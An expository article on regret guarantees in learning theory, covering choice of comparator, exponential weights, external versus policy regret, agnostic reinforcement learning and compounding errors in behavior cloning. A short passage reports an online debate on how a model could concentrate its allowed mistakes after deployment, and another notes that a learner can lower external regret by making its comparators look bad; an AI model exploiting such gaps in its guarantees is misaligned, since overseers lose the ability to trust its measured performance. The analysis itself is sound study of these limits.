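# Regret relative to whom? The choice of comparator in regret guarantees and in imitation of a human policy

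## What is a regret guarantee, and what is the comparator in it?

In machine learning, regret is how far a learner's performance falls short of a reference, and a regret guarantee is a theorem that sets an upper limit on that shortfall. The comparator is the policy, or rule of behaviour, that provides the reference. It may be the best policy the task allows, the best policy the learner's own software can represent, or the policy of an expert, possibly a human. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of programs that learn from rewards, describes regret as a gap in expected reward between the agent's policy and "a reference policy". The choice of comparator matters because a learner can have a small regret against one and a large regret against another.

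### Policy, episode, horizon and value

A video game illustrates the basic terms. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to play a simulated version of Super Mario Bros. The program received a description of the screen five times a second and chose which of four buttons (left, right, jump, speed) to press each time. The rule it used to choose buttons based on the screen is a policy. More generally, a policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each situation or "state". One attempt at a stage of the game is an episode, and the number of steps in an episode is the horizon, H. The stages had a limit of 60 seconds, so at five decisions a second H is at most 300. If Mario dies early, H can still be kept fixed by counting the remaining steps as time in an end state where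 every reward is zero.

The value of a policy, J, is the total reward that it collects over an episode, on average. Ross and colleagues scored their programs by the average distance Mario covered per stage, and the stages were some 4,200 to 4,300 units long, so J there could lie anywhere from 0 to about 4,300. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the general definition. An episode opens in a random starting state. At each step h, from 1 to H, the policy picks an action in the current state, and the environment returns a reward r_h and a new state, whose probabilities depend on the old state and the action. Then

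J(policy) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H],

where E is the average over all the chance in the policy and in the environment. Because each action affects the next state, two policies that start in the same place can spend the rest of the episode in quite different situations. A Mario who jumps too late ends up pressed against an obstacle that a better player clears from a distance.

For a single learned policy, regret is J(comparator) − J(learner). A learner that revises its policy over N rounds has a regret in each round, which theorists sum or average. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret goes to zero as N grows. The name is a little misleading, since such an algorithm may do badly for many rounds and is only guaranteed to match its comparator on average in the long run. The guarantee is usually worst-case, meaning that for every environment in a stated set, the regret stays below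 an expression in quantities such as H, N and the number of demonstrations.

### One learner, four regrets

In a hypothetical task scored from 0 to 100, the optimal policy averages only 95 because luck plays a part. A skilled human averages 80 and a novice 60. The learner chooses from a fixed set of policies, called its class. The best policy in that class averages 72, and the learner has found one that averages 70.

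| Comparator | Regret | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | J(optimal) − J(learner) | 95 − 70 = 25 |
| Skilled human demonstrator | J(human) − J(learner) | 80 − 70 = 10 |
| Best policy in the class | (largest J in the class) − J(learner) | 72 − 70 = 2 |
| Novice demonstrator | J(novice) − J(learner) | 60 − 70 = −10 |

The learner is the same in every row, so a developer who advertises a regret of 2 and a critic who complains of a regret of 25 could both be telling the truth.

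The usual comparator in reinforcement learning is the optimal policy. Matching it can take many episodes because the learner has to discover the best behaviour. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate this with a "combination lock", a chain of states with two actions in each. The good action leads one link further, the bad action leads to a dead end, and the only reward comes after H good actions in a row. A learner that picks at random succeeds on average once in 2^H episodes, which for H = 20 is about once in a million. More careful exploration reduces the number of episodes to a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. If a demonstrator knows the combination, the learner doesn't have to search at all, because one recorded episode contains the full combination. But if the demonstrator has the combination wrong, a learner that copies them exactly gets no reward, so it has zero regret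 relative to the demonstrator and the largest possible regret relative to the optimal policy.

Comparing the learner with the best policy in a class avoids some of this difficulty, provided that the class is limited. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), which studies systems that pass each question to one of several experts, explains why the limit is needed. If the comparator can switch to a new rule in every round with hindsight, it loses nothing in rounds where all the experts are wrong, while the learner's expected loss in each such round is at least (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of possible answers. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the algorithm. The standard comparator is therefore one fixed policy from a stated class.

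How large should the class be? That is up to the designer. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) makes no demand that the class be "correct", and allows it to build in limits on resources or requirements of fairness. It also notes that a more complex class can raise the reward of the best-fitting policy. The learner pays for this in data. For ordinary prediction with losses between 0 and 1, Foster and Rakhlin prove that a learner which picks the best fit to n independent examples has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a loss that exceeds the best in a finite class by no more than

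√(2 ln(2 × class size / δ) / n).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound is about 0.046 for a class of a thousand predictors and 0.059 for a class of a million, so making the class a thousand times larger adds little. The formula covers only problems where predictions don't influence the next example. Regret to the class can rise without the learner getting worse. If the best member of a richer class in the five-score example scored 78, the same learner, scoring 70, would have a regret of 8 instead of 2.

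An expert is any policy that supplies demonstrations or corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the goal of imitation learning (learning from such demonstrations) as small regret to the expert, and they don't require the expert to be optimal. The expert can be a person or a program. Ross and colleagues used a human with a joystick for a kart-racing game and a planning program for Mario, and the formulas are the same for both. The comparator can also differ from the policy that produced the data. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), the learner sees only a corrupted version of the expert's actions, but its regret is still measured against the uncorrupted expert.

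Papers also use the symbol π* for different comparators. It stands for the optimal policy in Foster and Rakhlin's monograph, for the expert in Foster and colleagues, and for the best-fitting policy in the class in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*. A reader who carries the meaning over from one paper to another will misread J(π*) − J(learner).

### What regret to an expert leaves out

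Regret to the optimum splits into two parts:

J(optimal) − J(learner) = [J(optimal) − J(expert)] + [J(expert) − J(learner)].

The left bracket is the expert's own shortfall, and the right is the learner's regret relative to the expert. The 25 points split into 15 and 10 when the expert is the skilled human, and into 35 and −10 when it is the novice. An imitation guarantee limits only the learner's regret relative to the expert. More demonstrations will not reduce the expert's shortfall, because it does not depend on the learner's data. A perfect copy of the novice would have zero regret relative to the novice and 35 points of regret relative to the optimum.

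The shortfall can't be measured separately and added on using the demonstrations alone. In the setting of Foster and colleagues, the learner observes the expert's states and actions but never the rewards, so the same recordings could come from an expert that is excellent under one reward function and poor under another. Ross and colleagues had other evidence about their Mario expert, a near-optimal planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each action exactly. For an expert like that, the two regrets are nearly equal.

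Regret can be calculated the same way against the best policy in a class. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024), which studies predictions that feed into later decisions, calls this "excess regret" to distinguish it from regret against the optimum with full information. In the five-score example, the excess regret is 2, which more data can remove. The remaining 23 points are the gap between the best policy in the class and the optimum with full information, and only a different class can reduce that gap.

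### When the class contains the expert

Realizability is the assumption that the learner's class contains the expert's policy, so the software can represent it. This does not guarantee that the learner will find the right policy. Foster and colleagues assume realizability for their main results.

If the expert is in the policy class, the best policy in the class scores at least as well as the expert. Regret to the expert is then never larger than regret to the best policy in the class, so a learner that competes with the class also competes with the expert. The reverse doesn't follow, since the expert may be one of the weaker policies.

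Without realizability, neither guarantee implies the other. The skilled human scores 80 points, more than any policy in the class, so a learner can come within 2 points of the best policy in the class and still trail the human by 10. Conversely, if the novice's policy is also outside the class, a learner that scores 60 has no regret relative to the novice but is 12 points behind the best policy in the class.

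It is hard to be sure that the assumption holds. The Mario planner used the game's internal state, whereas the learner used four linear classifiers, one per button, that took features of the screen as input. Probably no setting of those classifiers would reproduce the planner's choice on every screen. The same problem arises when a human demonstrator notices or remembers something that the learner's inputs lack.

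### Two meanings of "regret"

Ross and Bagnell (2014) warn in a footnote to *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that the literature uses "regret" in two senses, and their own theorem contains both.

In the statistical sense, regret is how much worse a learner does than the best possible predictor, called "Bayes-optimal", which uses the true probabilities. Suppose it rains on 70% of days when the morning sky looks a certain way. The best forecast for those days is rain, and it is wrong 30% of the time. A forecaster who is wrong 34% of the time has a statistical regret of 4 percentage points, because the unavoidable 30% doesn't count.

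Online regret does not require probabilities. An opponent may choose the sequence of outcomes, and the comparator is the fixed hypothesis that does best on that sequence in hindsight. Foster and Rakhlin give a small example with two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1", and outcomes that alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. A learner that always follows whichever hypothesis has done better so far, and chooses 0 when they are tied, is wrong every time. After ten rounds it has made ten mistakes and each hypothesis has made five, so its online regret is 5. But a learner with zero online regret would still have been wrong in half the rounds, because neither hypothesis captures the obvious alternating pattern.

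The two senses are connected. When the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the loss is convex, Foster and Rakhlin show that averaging the online learner's successive predictors gives a predictor whose expected loss exceeds the best in the class by at most the expected total online regret divided by the number of rounds. An online regret of 20 over 1,000 rounds thus becomes an excess of at most 0.02. That excess is still relative to the class. To turn it into a distance from the best possible predictor takes realizability again, this time in the form that the class contains the true relation between inputs and outcomes. (Foster and Rakhlin also use "regret" as a synonym for this excess over the best in the class, a statistical quantity with a comparator from the class, so the footnote's two senses are not quite the whole list.)

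### Three questions to put to a bound

Who is the comparator, in which situations does the bound score it, and which error terms must be small for the bound to mean anything? The theorem of Ross and Bagnell is a good one to practise on. It concerns AggreVaTe, an extension of DAgger, the algorithm in which an expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. In each round of AggreVaTe the current policy plays up to a random step and tries some action, and then the expert takes over while the algorithm records how much cost follows. In terms of reward, and with unlimited data in every round, the bound for the best of the N learned policies is

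J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ H × (ε_class + ε_regret) + a remainder that shrinks as N grows.

The comparator on the left side is the expert, and the right side has two others. ε_regret is regret in the online sense, where the comparator is the best fixed policy in the class. ε_class is regret in the statistical sense, where the comparator is the best action in each state. It is the average loss per step from following the best policy in the class instead of taking that action, with the expert acting afterwards.

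Both error terms are averages over states that arose while the learner's successive policies were in control, with optional help from the expert in early rounds. The best fixed policy in the class is therefore evaluated on states that other policies reached. If it had been in control from the start, it might have reached different states. What *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) calls policy regret accounts for this possibility, while external regret does not.

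As the number of rounds grows, a no-regret algorithm drives ε_regret to zero and the remainder vanishes too, but ε_class does not. Under the theorem, the learner can therefore still fall short of the expert by up to H × ε_class in the limit. With 300 steps and an ε_class of 0.05, that gap is 15 points, on a task where the learner can lose at most one point per step. More rounds with the same class won't bring ε_class to zero if no policy in it chooses well enough on those states.

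## What does it mean to do as well as the best policy in a class?

In Ross and Bagnell's bound, ε_regret shrinks because a no-regret algorithm picks each new policy, as in DAgger. The standard no-regret algorithm for a finite class is exponential weights, also called Hedge. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the algorithm's small regret "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning".

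### Exponential weights

A learner has K fixed policies and N rounds. In each round every policy has a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. When the round is over, the learner sees the losses of all K policies, including those it didn't follow. (The literature calls these policies "experts", though they need not demonstrate anything or be any good.) The algorithm, which *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) sets out in a slightly different version, runs as follows:

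1. Give every policy a weight of 1.
2. Pick a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it for one round.
3. Multiply the weight of each policy by e^(−η × its loss in that round), where η is a small positive number, the learning rate.
4. Return to step 2.

Exponential weights gradually lowers the probability of choosing policies that keep losing, rather than dropping them at once. This avoids the failure of following the current leader in Foster and Rakhlin's example of alternating outcomes. With η = 0.74, exponential weights picks each hypothesis with probability 50% in odd rounds, and the wrong one with probability 68% in even rounds. It makes 5.9 mistakes on average over the ten rounds, so its regret is 0.9, compared with 5 for following the leader.

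The proof of the general bound follows the sum of the weights, which starts at K. The sum can't fall below the final weight of the best policy, which is e^(−η × L_best), where L_best is that policy's total loss. Each round also shrinks the sum. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, it shrinks at least by the factor e^(−η × the learner's expected loss + η²/8). Combining the two facts over N rounds gives

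L_learner − L_best ≤ (ln K)/η + ηN/8.

A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to drop bad policies. A large η makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln K / N), and then

regret ≤ √((N/2) ln K).

This guarantee holds on average over the learner's own random choices, for any sequence of losses. The learner must know N in advance to set η. The version in *Online Learning with Many Experts* avoids this by lowering η over the rounds, but its guarantee is looser, at 4√(N ln K).

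With a million rounds and K = 1,000, the bound is about 1,860 extra losses, or fewer than two per thousand rounds. So the learner does almost as well as the best of the thousand policies, without knowing beforehand which one that is.

### A larger class

With K = 1,000,000 the bound rises by about 770, to about 2,630. If the larger class contains the smaller one, its best policy is at least as good as the old comparator. The guarantee on the learner's total loss improves only if the new best policy incurs over 770 fewer losses than the old one. Over a million rounds, that is a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Over 100 rounds, the two bounds are about 19 and 26, and the new best policy would need to incur nearly 8 fewer losses.

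A class can also be so large that the bound is useless. Suppose the class contains one policy for every possible sequence of N yes-or-no answers. One of these 2^N policies is right every time, so the comparator makes no mistakes. But ln K is about 0.69N and the bound comes to 0.59N, which is more than the N/2 mistakes a learner would expect to make by tossing a coin.

### What an average leaves open

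A regret bound limits only the total regret. A regret of 1,860 over a million rounds could mean about one extra mistake every 540 rounds, 1,860 extra mistakes in a row starting at any point, or 1,860 extra mistakes on the rounds that matter most.

Giving the important rounds a larger loss does not help either. The formula requires losses between 0 and 1, so if a wrong decision can kill a patient, a death has to count as 1 and ordinary mistakes as small fractions of that. On this scale, the bound only rules out more than 1,860 excess deaths.

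Losses that the comparator also incurs add nothing to regret. Suppose policy A is right for the first 500,000 rounds and wrong for the next 500,000, while policy B does the reverse. Exponential weights soon settles on A. When A begins to fail, it has a lead of 500,000 over B, so the algorithm follows A almost until B catches up at the end, and is wrong in nearly all of the last 500,000 rounds. Its regret is only half of one loss, because each fixed policy was also wrong 500,000 times.

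People disagree about how much this matters for AI safety. In one online exchange, a critic imagined a model whose total regret was 1,000 below the provable limit. Its next 1,000 answers could all be wrong without violating the bound, so a developer couldn't make an error improbable by repeating the question. A defender of such bounds agreed, but replied that the developer could run the task 1,001 times, which would probably take a tiny fraction of the training time.

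The reply works for some tasks, such as searching another system for inputs that make it misbehave. A search that misses 10% of the time is still useful there, since one hit exposes the flaw. But the comparator has to be able to do the task, the developer has to recognise a success, and the failures along the way must do no lasting damage. The reply therefore doesn't cover a single irreversible action, which can't be retried 1,001 times.

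The critic also worried that the unused regret might "come due" after deployment, when human feedback could be too slow to help. The defender agreed that it might, but said this was true of any machine-learning system. Using up the regret during training would require knowing the exact limit and finding every mistake the model could make, which the defender called "extremely infeasible". The online guarantee also holds only for rounds in which the learner still receives losses and updates, so it does not cover new inputs once a developer freezes the model and deploys it.

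### External regret and the trap

So far the learner's choices have had no effect on later losses. When they do, "the loss of the best fixed policy" is ambiguous. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* writes the loss in round t as a function f_t of all the learner's actions up to then, x_1 to x_t. The two kinds of regret against a fixed action y are

external regret = sum over t of f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), x_t) − f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), y)

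policy regret = sum over t of f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − f_t(y, …, y).

External regret calculates the comparator's loss by replacing the learner's current action with the comparator's action y, leaving the learner's earlier actions unchanged. If the environment reacts to earlier actions, no learner could obtain that loss, because playing y in every round would change how the environment reacts. Policy regret uses the loss the learner would have had by playing y from the beginning. The two are the same when the environment doesn't react.

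External regret and policy regret can differ greatly. Suppose a learner has two actions, left and right. Neither incurs a loss in the first round, but going left in that round leads permanently to a state where every action incurs a loss of 1 per round. If the learner goes right instead, it never incurs a loss. Over a million rounds, a learner that starts with left loses 999,999. Its external regret is zero, because in every state it visited, right would have incurred the same loss as left. Its policy regret is 999,999, because a policy that always went right would have lost nothing. A developer who looked only at external regret would conclude that the learner was performing perfectly.

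The paper uses this trap to prove that for every learner there is an environment in which its policy regret against the best constant action grows in proportion to N. The learner has no information before the first round, and at least one of the k actions has a probability of 1/k or more of being its first choice. If that action is the trap, the expected policy regret is at least (N − 1)/k, which is about 100,000 for ten actions and a million rounds. A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help, because the action that is fatal in one environment is harmless in another. A learner might instead ask a supervisor before it tries something new, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proposes.

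An algorithm can even lower its external regret by increasing its comparator's loss. The paper remarks that such an algorithm "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, every action has a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action forever incurs a loss of 1 in nearly every round, but so does each alternative in the external-regret formula, so the regret stops growing.

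A learner can also do badly without irreversible traps. EXP3 is a relative of exponential weights for problems where the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. If the environment copies EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it, the algorithm drifts towards choosing all k actions equally often and loses about 1/k per round indefinitely. It would have lost much less by playing any single action throughout.

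### When the environment forgets

A useful guarantee on policy regret returns if the losses depend only on the current action and the previous m. The same paper describes a simple way to obtain it from an existing algorithm. The learner holds each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and passes the block's average loss to the algorithm as if it came from one round. After the first m rounds of a block, the environment remembers nothing except the current action, so the losses are the ones that this action would have brought if the learner had always played it. If R(n) bounds the ordinary regret of the original algorithm over n rounds, then

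policy regret ≤ τ × R(N/τ) + N × m/τ + τ.

With longer blocks, earlier actions affect less of the data, but the algorithm has fewer chances to learn. For an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as √N, the best τ is around N^(1/3), and policy regret then grows as N^(2/3). With a million rounds, R(n) = √n, m = 1 and τ = 100, the bound on policy regret is 20,100, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret. The bound per round still approaches zero as N grows.

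Later papers restrict the environment in other ways. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but caps the total size of the environment's reaction at roughly √N, which a permanent trap would exceed. Short memory isn't enough in games where the opponent's behaviour also affects a changing state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that low policy regret can be unattainable in these games even against an opponent with no memory, if its response rule changes over time. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) therefore assumes a fixed response rule as well as bounded memory, so that the opponent's behaviour stabilises once the learner has kept the same policy for m episodes.

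Episodic tasks are easier than any of these. The environment resets after H steps, so a trap can affect at most the rest of one episode. J(comparator) is, by definition, the comparator's score in the states it reaches by itself. Given enough episodes, a learner can therefore compete with the best policy in a class in the sense that matters.

### The price without an expert

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study how many episodes that is. The learner has to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy for which

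J(learner) ≥ (largest J in the class) − ε.

Rewards are scaled so that the total for an episode is at most 1. "Agnostic" means that the optimal policy may lie outside the class.

Exponential weights needs little data because every round shows the loss of every policy. The same is true of supervised learning, where one labelled photograph can test a million classifiers. In reinforcement learning, however, an episode shows only what followed from the actions the learner took. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, pointed out in 1999 that episodes recorded under one policy may be of little use for judging another, because the two may soon choose different actions. With the obvious method of trying each policy separately, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of policies, K, instead of ln K.

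Their alternative requires a simulator that the learner can start from any state. The learner simulates both available actions from the opening state, then both actions from each resulting state, and so on for H steps. Every deterministic policy follows one path through the resulting tree, so a single tree gives a score for every policy in the class. The number of trees needed grows only with ln K, but each has about 2^H nodes.

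For values between 0 and 1, a standard calculation shows that about 530 trees are enough to estimate the values of all the policies in a class of 1,000 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. A class of a million needs about 880. The policy with the highest estimate is then within 0.2 of the best. At H = 20, building the trees takes about 1.1 billion simulated steps for the small class and 1.8 billion for the large one. Trying each policy separately would take about 11 million and 17.5 billion steps, so the trees use fewer steps only when there are many policies. At H = 40, each tree would have about two trillion nodes. Kearns and colleagues suggest building only the branches that a search through the policies visits, which reduces the work in practice.

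Without such a simulator, the learner can act at random and use each episode to evaluate every policy that would have taken the same actions, correcting for how rarely such a match occurs. According to Jia and colleagues, this method, called importance sampling, needs on the order of A^H × ln K / ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions. In the Mario game, four buttons allow 16 combinations per step, so over 300 steps A^H is about 10^361.

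Could a better algorithm avoid such numbers? Not for every class. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that for some classes any algorithm needs at least the order of

min(A^H, K, S × A) / ε²

samples, where S is the number of states, even with a simulator. So at least one of the three quantities has to be manageable. In a task with images as input and a neural network as the policy, all of them are usually enormous. The theorem is about the worst case, and reinforcement learning has of course mastered games such as Go, where the number of positions is far too large for a table.

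Jia and colleagues distinguish easy classes from hard ones by a quantity called spanning capacity, C. In an environment with deterministic transitions, the policies in a class can together reach some number of state-action pairs at a given step. C is the largest such number over all steps and all deterministic environments. If a reward is hidden at one of those pairs, the learner may have to try them all.

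C can be small even when the class is huge. Suppose every policy takes action 0 everywhere except in one state of its own, where it takes action 1. There may be billions of such policies, but in a given environment a policy leaves the all-zero path only if its own state is on that path. With H = 20, C is 21, whereas 2^H is about a million. With a simulator, the number of samples required is between the order of C × ln(1/δ)/ε² and H × C × ln(K/δ)/ε². *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains the same upper bound, also by adapting the trees of Kearns and colleagues.

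A small C is no longer sufficient when the learner has to play whole episodes. The counterexample uses 2^(2H) combination locks, and each episode starts in a random one. In a small fraction of the locks, the right sequence of actions earns a reward with probability 3/4. In all other cases the probability is 1/2. The states are labelled so that the learner can't detect a wrong action until the end. Solving a lock takes repeated attempts, but the learner almost never meets the same lock twice. With a simulator, it could return to a lock and try again. Jia and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed can grow faster than any polynomial in C, H and 1/ε.

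They recover a polynomial bound under an extra condition, the "sunflower" property. The class must have a small core of M policies, and every policy in the class may depart from the core only by way of at most D special states. Their algorithm, POPLER, then needs on the order of

(1/ε² + H × D⁶ × C / ε⁴) × M² × ln(K/δ)

episodes, leaving out lesser factors. Polynomial doesn't mean cheap. Take policies that depart from action 0 in at most two states, so that D = 2, C is around H² and a core of H + 1 policies is enough. For ε = 0.1 and H = 20, the formula gives about two trillion episodes before the logarithm, against 100 million for importance sampling. POPLER becomes the cheaper of the two only at around 40 steps. Jia and colleagues show that neither a small C nor the sunflower property is enough without the other, and they leave open which condition exactly separates the learnable classes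 from the rest.

One reason to take an expert as the comparator is that the learner can then copy one policy instead of ranking K policies by trial and error.

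## Why do small copying errors grow when the comparator is an expert?

The simplest way to copy an expert is behavior cloning, which trains a program on recordings of the expert to predict the expert's action in each situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, but when the program runs, each action affects the next situation. One mistake can therefore take it to situations that the recordings don't contain, where more mistakes follow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on regret to the expert then grows with the square of the horizon.

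### Where the square comes from

Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that each step has a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the H steps of an episode that the expert plays. Then

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ H²ε.

To see why, imagine that the expert and the learner play the same episode side by side, with the same luck.

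1. Until the learner's first error, both are in the same states and collect the same rewards.
2. If the first error comes at step h, the learner can lose the reward of that step and of every later one. That is H − h + 1 points, and never more than H.
3. The learner makes its first error in a state that the expert also reached. The probability that this happens at step h is therefore at most ε_h, the learner's error rate at step h in the expert's states.
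4. Adding up the steps gives a loss of at most H × (ε_1 + … + ε_H), which is H × Hε.

One factor of H is the number of chances to make a first error, and the other is the number of steps that error can spoil.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 points out of 100. At the same error rate, a learner making 100 unconnected predictions would lose 0.1 points. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the H available points, ε must be at most 0.01/H, which is one error in 10,000 steps for H = 100 and one in 30,000 for the 300-step Mario game. At ε = 0.001, the bound for a 1,000-step episode equals the whole score, so it is useless.

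### Examples that reach the bound

Some tasks reach the bound exactly. Suppose an episode starts at a junction where one road earns a point at every step and the other leads to a dead end with no rewards. The expert always takes the good road. The learner takes the wrong one 10% of the time and otherwise copies the expert perfectly, so its error rate averaged over 100 steps is 0.001. The expert scores 100 and the learner averages 90, so the loss is the full 10 points that the bound allows. In general, the learner in such a task scores (1 − Hε) × J(expert). Ross and colleagues give an equivalent formula, written in costs instead of rewards, for Ross and Bagnell's example.

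The loss is about half as large when errors are spread over the episode. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that errs with probability ε at every step and never recovers. With the same numbers, this learner loses 4.9 points.

The growth does not require a dead end either. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for a program that predicts each output in a sequence from the one before. In training the program receives the correct previous output, but in use it receives only its own. The formula fits a sequence of zeros and ones in which a wrong output makes all the following ones wrong until a second error cancels the first. Over 100 outputs with an error rate of ε = 0.001, the program makes 4.7 mistakes on average.

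In all these examples, training controls ε, which measures errors in the states that the expert reaches, but the learner's value depends on the states that the learner itself reaches. After the first error, the two sets of states can differ completely, and ε then doesn't measure what the learner will do. For example, a person who always drives in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back from the verge. Two programs trained on recordings of this driver could have the same error rate on new recordings, even if one would steer back from the verge and the other would drive into the ditch. The bound must hold for both programs, so it has to be large enough to cover the second. The loss can be much smaller when mistakes are easy to repair, a property known as recoverability, and the learner knows how to repair them.

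### No algorithm escapes in the worst case

The junction example assumes an error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning would lose nothing on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration. The example therefore doesn't settle whether quadratic growth is unavoidable for a learner with plenty of data.

Rajaraman and colleagues study tasks with S states and n recorded episodes. The expert may follow a different rule at each step, so knowing its action in a state at step 7 doesn't help predict its action in that state at step 8. Behavior cloning copies the expert wherever the recordings cover the state and step, and guesses elsewhere. If the expert reaches a state with probability p at some step, all n recordings miss the state at that step with probability (1 − p)^n. The state therefore adds at most p(1 − p)^n to the error rate at that step, which is never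 more than about 0.37/n. All S states together add at most about 0.37 × S/n, so by the H²ε bound the loss is at most on the order of S × H²/n.

They then prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. For every learner there is a task in which it loses at least the order of

min(H, S × H²/n).

This holds even if the learner plays n episodes itself and can ask the expert about every state it reaches.

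The construction relies on the learner knowing nothing about a state it has never met, neither what the expert would do there nor where each action leads. The learner has to guess, and a wrong guess can make it lose all reward for the rest of the episode. In a simple example, chance puts the player at every step in a common state or in one of 20 rare states, each with probability 1/n, where n is the number of recorded episodes. One of two actions is right, depending on the state and the step. The right action earns a point and leads to a new random draw, while the wrong one leads to a dead end. About 37% of the rare states at any given step are missing from the data, and the learner guesses wrong in half of those. With n = 10,000, it loses about 1.8 points on average in episodes of 100 steps and about 7.2 in episodes of 200 steps.

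Asking the expert doesn't help here, because chance determines which states come up. A learner that asks for advice at every step of n episodes will meet no more rare states, on average, than the recordings contain. This result depends on having a separate rule for each step. If the same action were right in a state at every step, each episode would offer 100 chances to see that state, and after 10,000 episodes hardly any state would be new.

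Knowing how the environment responds to actions does help. In the task above, a learner with that knowledge could see that one of the two actions leads to a state the expert never visits. For experts that don't randomise, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this knowledge to keep its loss at most on the order of S × H^1.5/n. It copies the expert's action in states where one was recorded, and in other states it chooses actions that make its visits to states resemble the expert's.

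If the expert randomises, the H²ε bound still holds when ε is the average total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities. Estimating those probabilities accurately takes a lot of data, but a more direct proof shows that copying the observed frequencies loses at most on the order of S × H² × (ln n)/n. These are worst-case results, and Foster and colleagues' analysis of log loss gives conditions under which the loss does not grow with H.

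### Continuous actions

A robot's actions are often continuous quantities, such as angles or forces. If the expert steers 3.18 degrees and the learner 3.17, that counts as an error under the definition used so far. The learner will almost never match the expert exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the H²ε bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures the distance between the two actions. It shows that a small distance on the expert's states can grow exponentially when the learner acts by itself, even in tasks that look easy.

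Their main theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The next state is a smooth function of the current state and action, without randomness. The learner doesn't know this function.
- The system is exponentially stable, so the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor per step. This is true both when the expert is in control and when nobody is.
- The expert's action is a smooth function of the state, also without randomness.
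- The learner's policy is "simple". It looks only at the current state and responds smoothly, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state.

Under these assumptions, there is a family of tasks in which a learner can reach a small training error, ε_n, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows. But for every algorithm that produces simple policies, some task in the family has an expected loss of at least a constant times

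min(1.05^H × ε_n, a cap).

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 300. Since ε_n is a sum over the episode, the corresponding factor in the H²ε bound is H, which is 100 in the first case and 300 in the second. The cap depends on how sharply the policy may respond to the state and not on H, so the theorem doesn't imply that the learner loses most of its score. The theorem applies to any algorithm that learns only from the recordings, even if it knows the reward function.

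The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Let x be a deviation in a direction the expert never shows, and suppose the learner responds to it with an action a × x. In one version of the construction, a learner that matches the demonstrations multiplies x at each step by 1.5 + a in the first system and by −0.875 + a in the second. For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second. No value satisfies both conditions, and the best compromise, about −0.31, makes x grow by 19% per step in either system, so a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after about 40 steps. A learner that did nothing would be safe, because both systems are stable when left alone. But it wouldn't be imitating the expert, whose actions cancel the force that keeps the first system stable.

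In experiments on this construction, Simchowitz and colleagues found that error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while error in actual use rose. Random actions did worse than the trained policies at first but better in the end, because their errors didn't accumulate.

If the system may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^H and the theorem covers every algorithm and every kind of policy, provided the state has enough dimensions. But plain behavior cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the system and the expert's states are spread smoothly in all directions.

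### Several actions at once

One way around the theorem is to drop the requirement that the policy look at the state before every action. Action chunking does this by having the policy predict the next k actions from one observation and carry out several of them before it looks again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this removes the exponential growth in systems that are stable by themselves. With long enough chunks, the squared distance from the expert's path is at most a constant times the training error, whatever the horizon. This result assumes that the policy would stabilise some model of the system, which needn't be accurate.

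While the robot carries out a chunk of actions, it can't overreact to deviations, and the natural stability of the system shrinks them. Suppose that a deviation shrinks by 10% per step and that each new look at the state can multiply it by 5. After 16 steps only 18.5% of the deviation is left, so even multiplied by 5 it is smaller than it was at the start. Chunks needn't be very long, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the multiplication factor.

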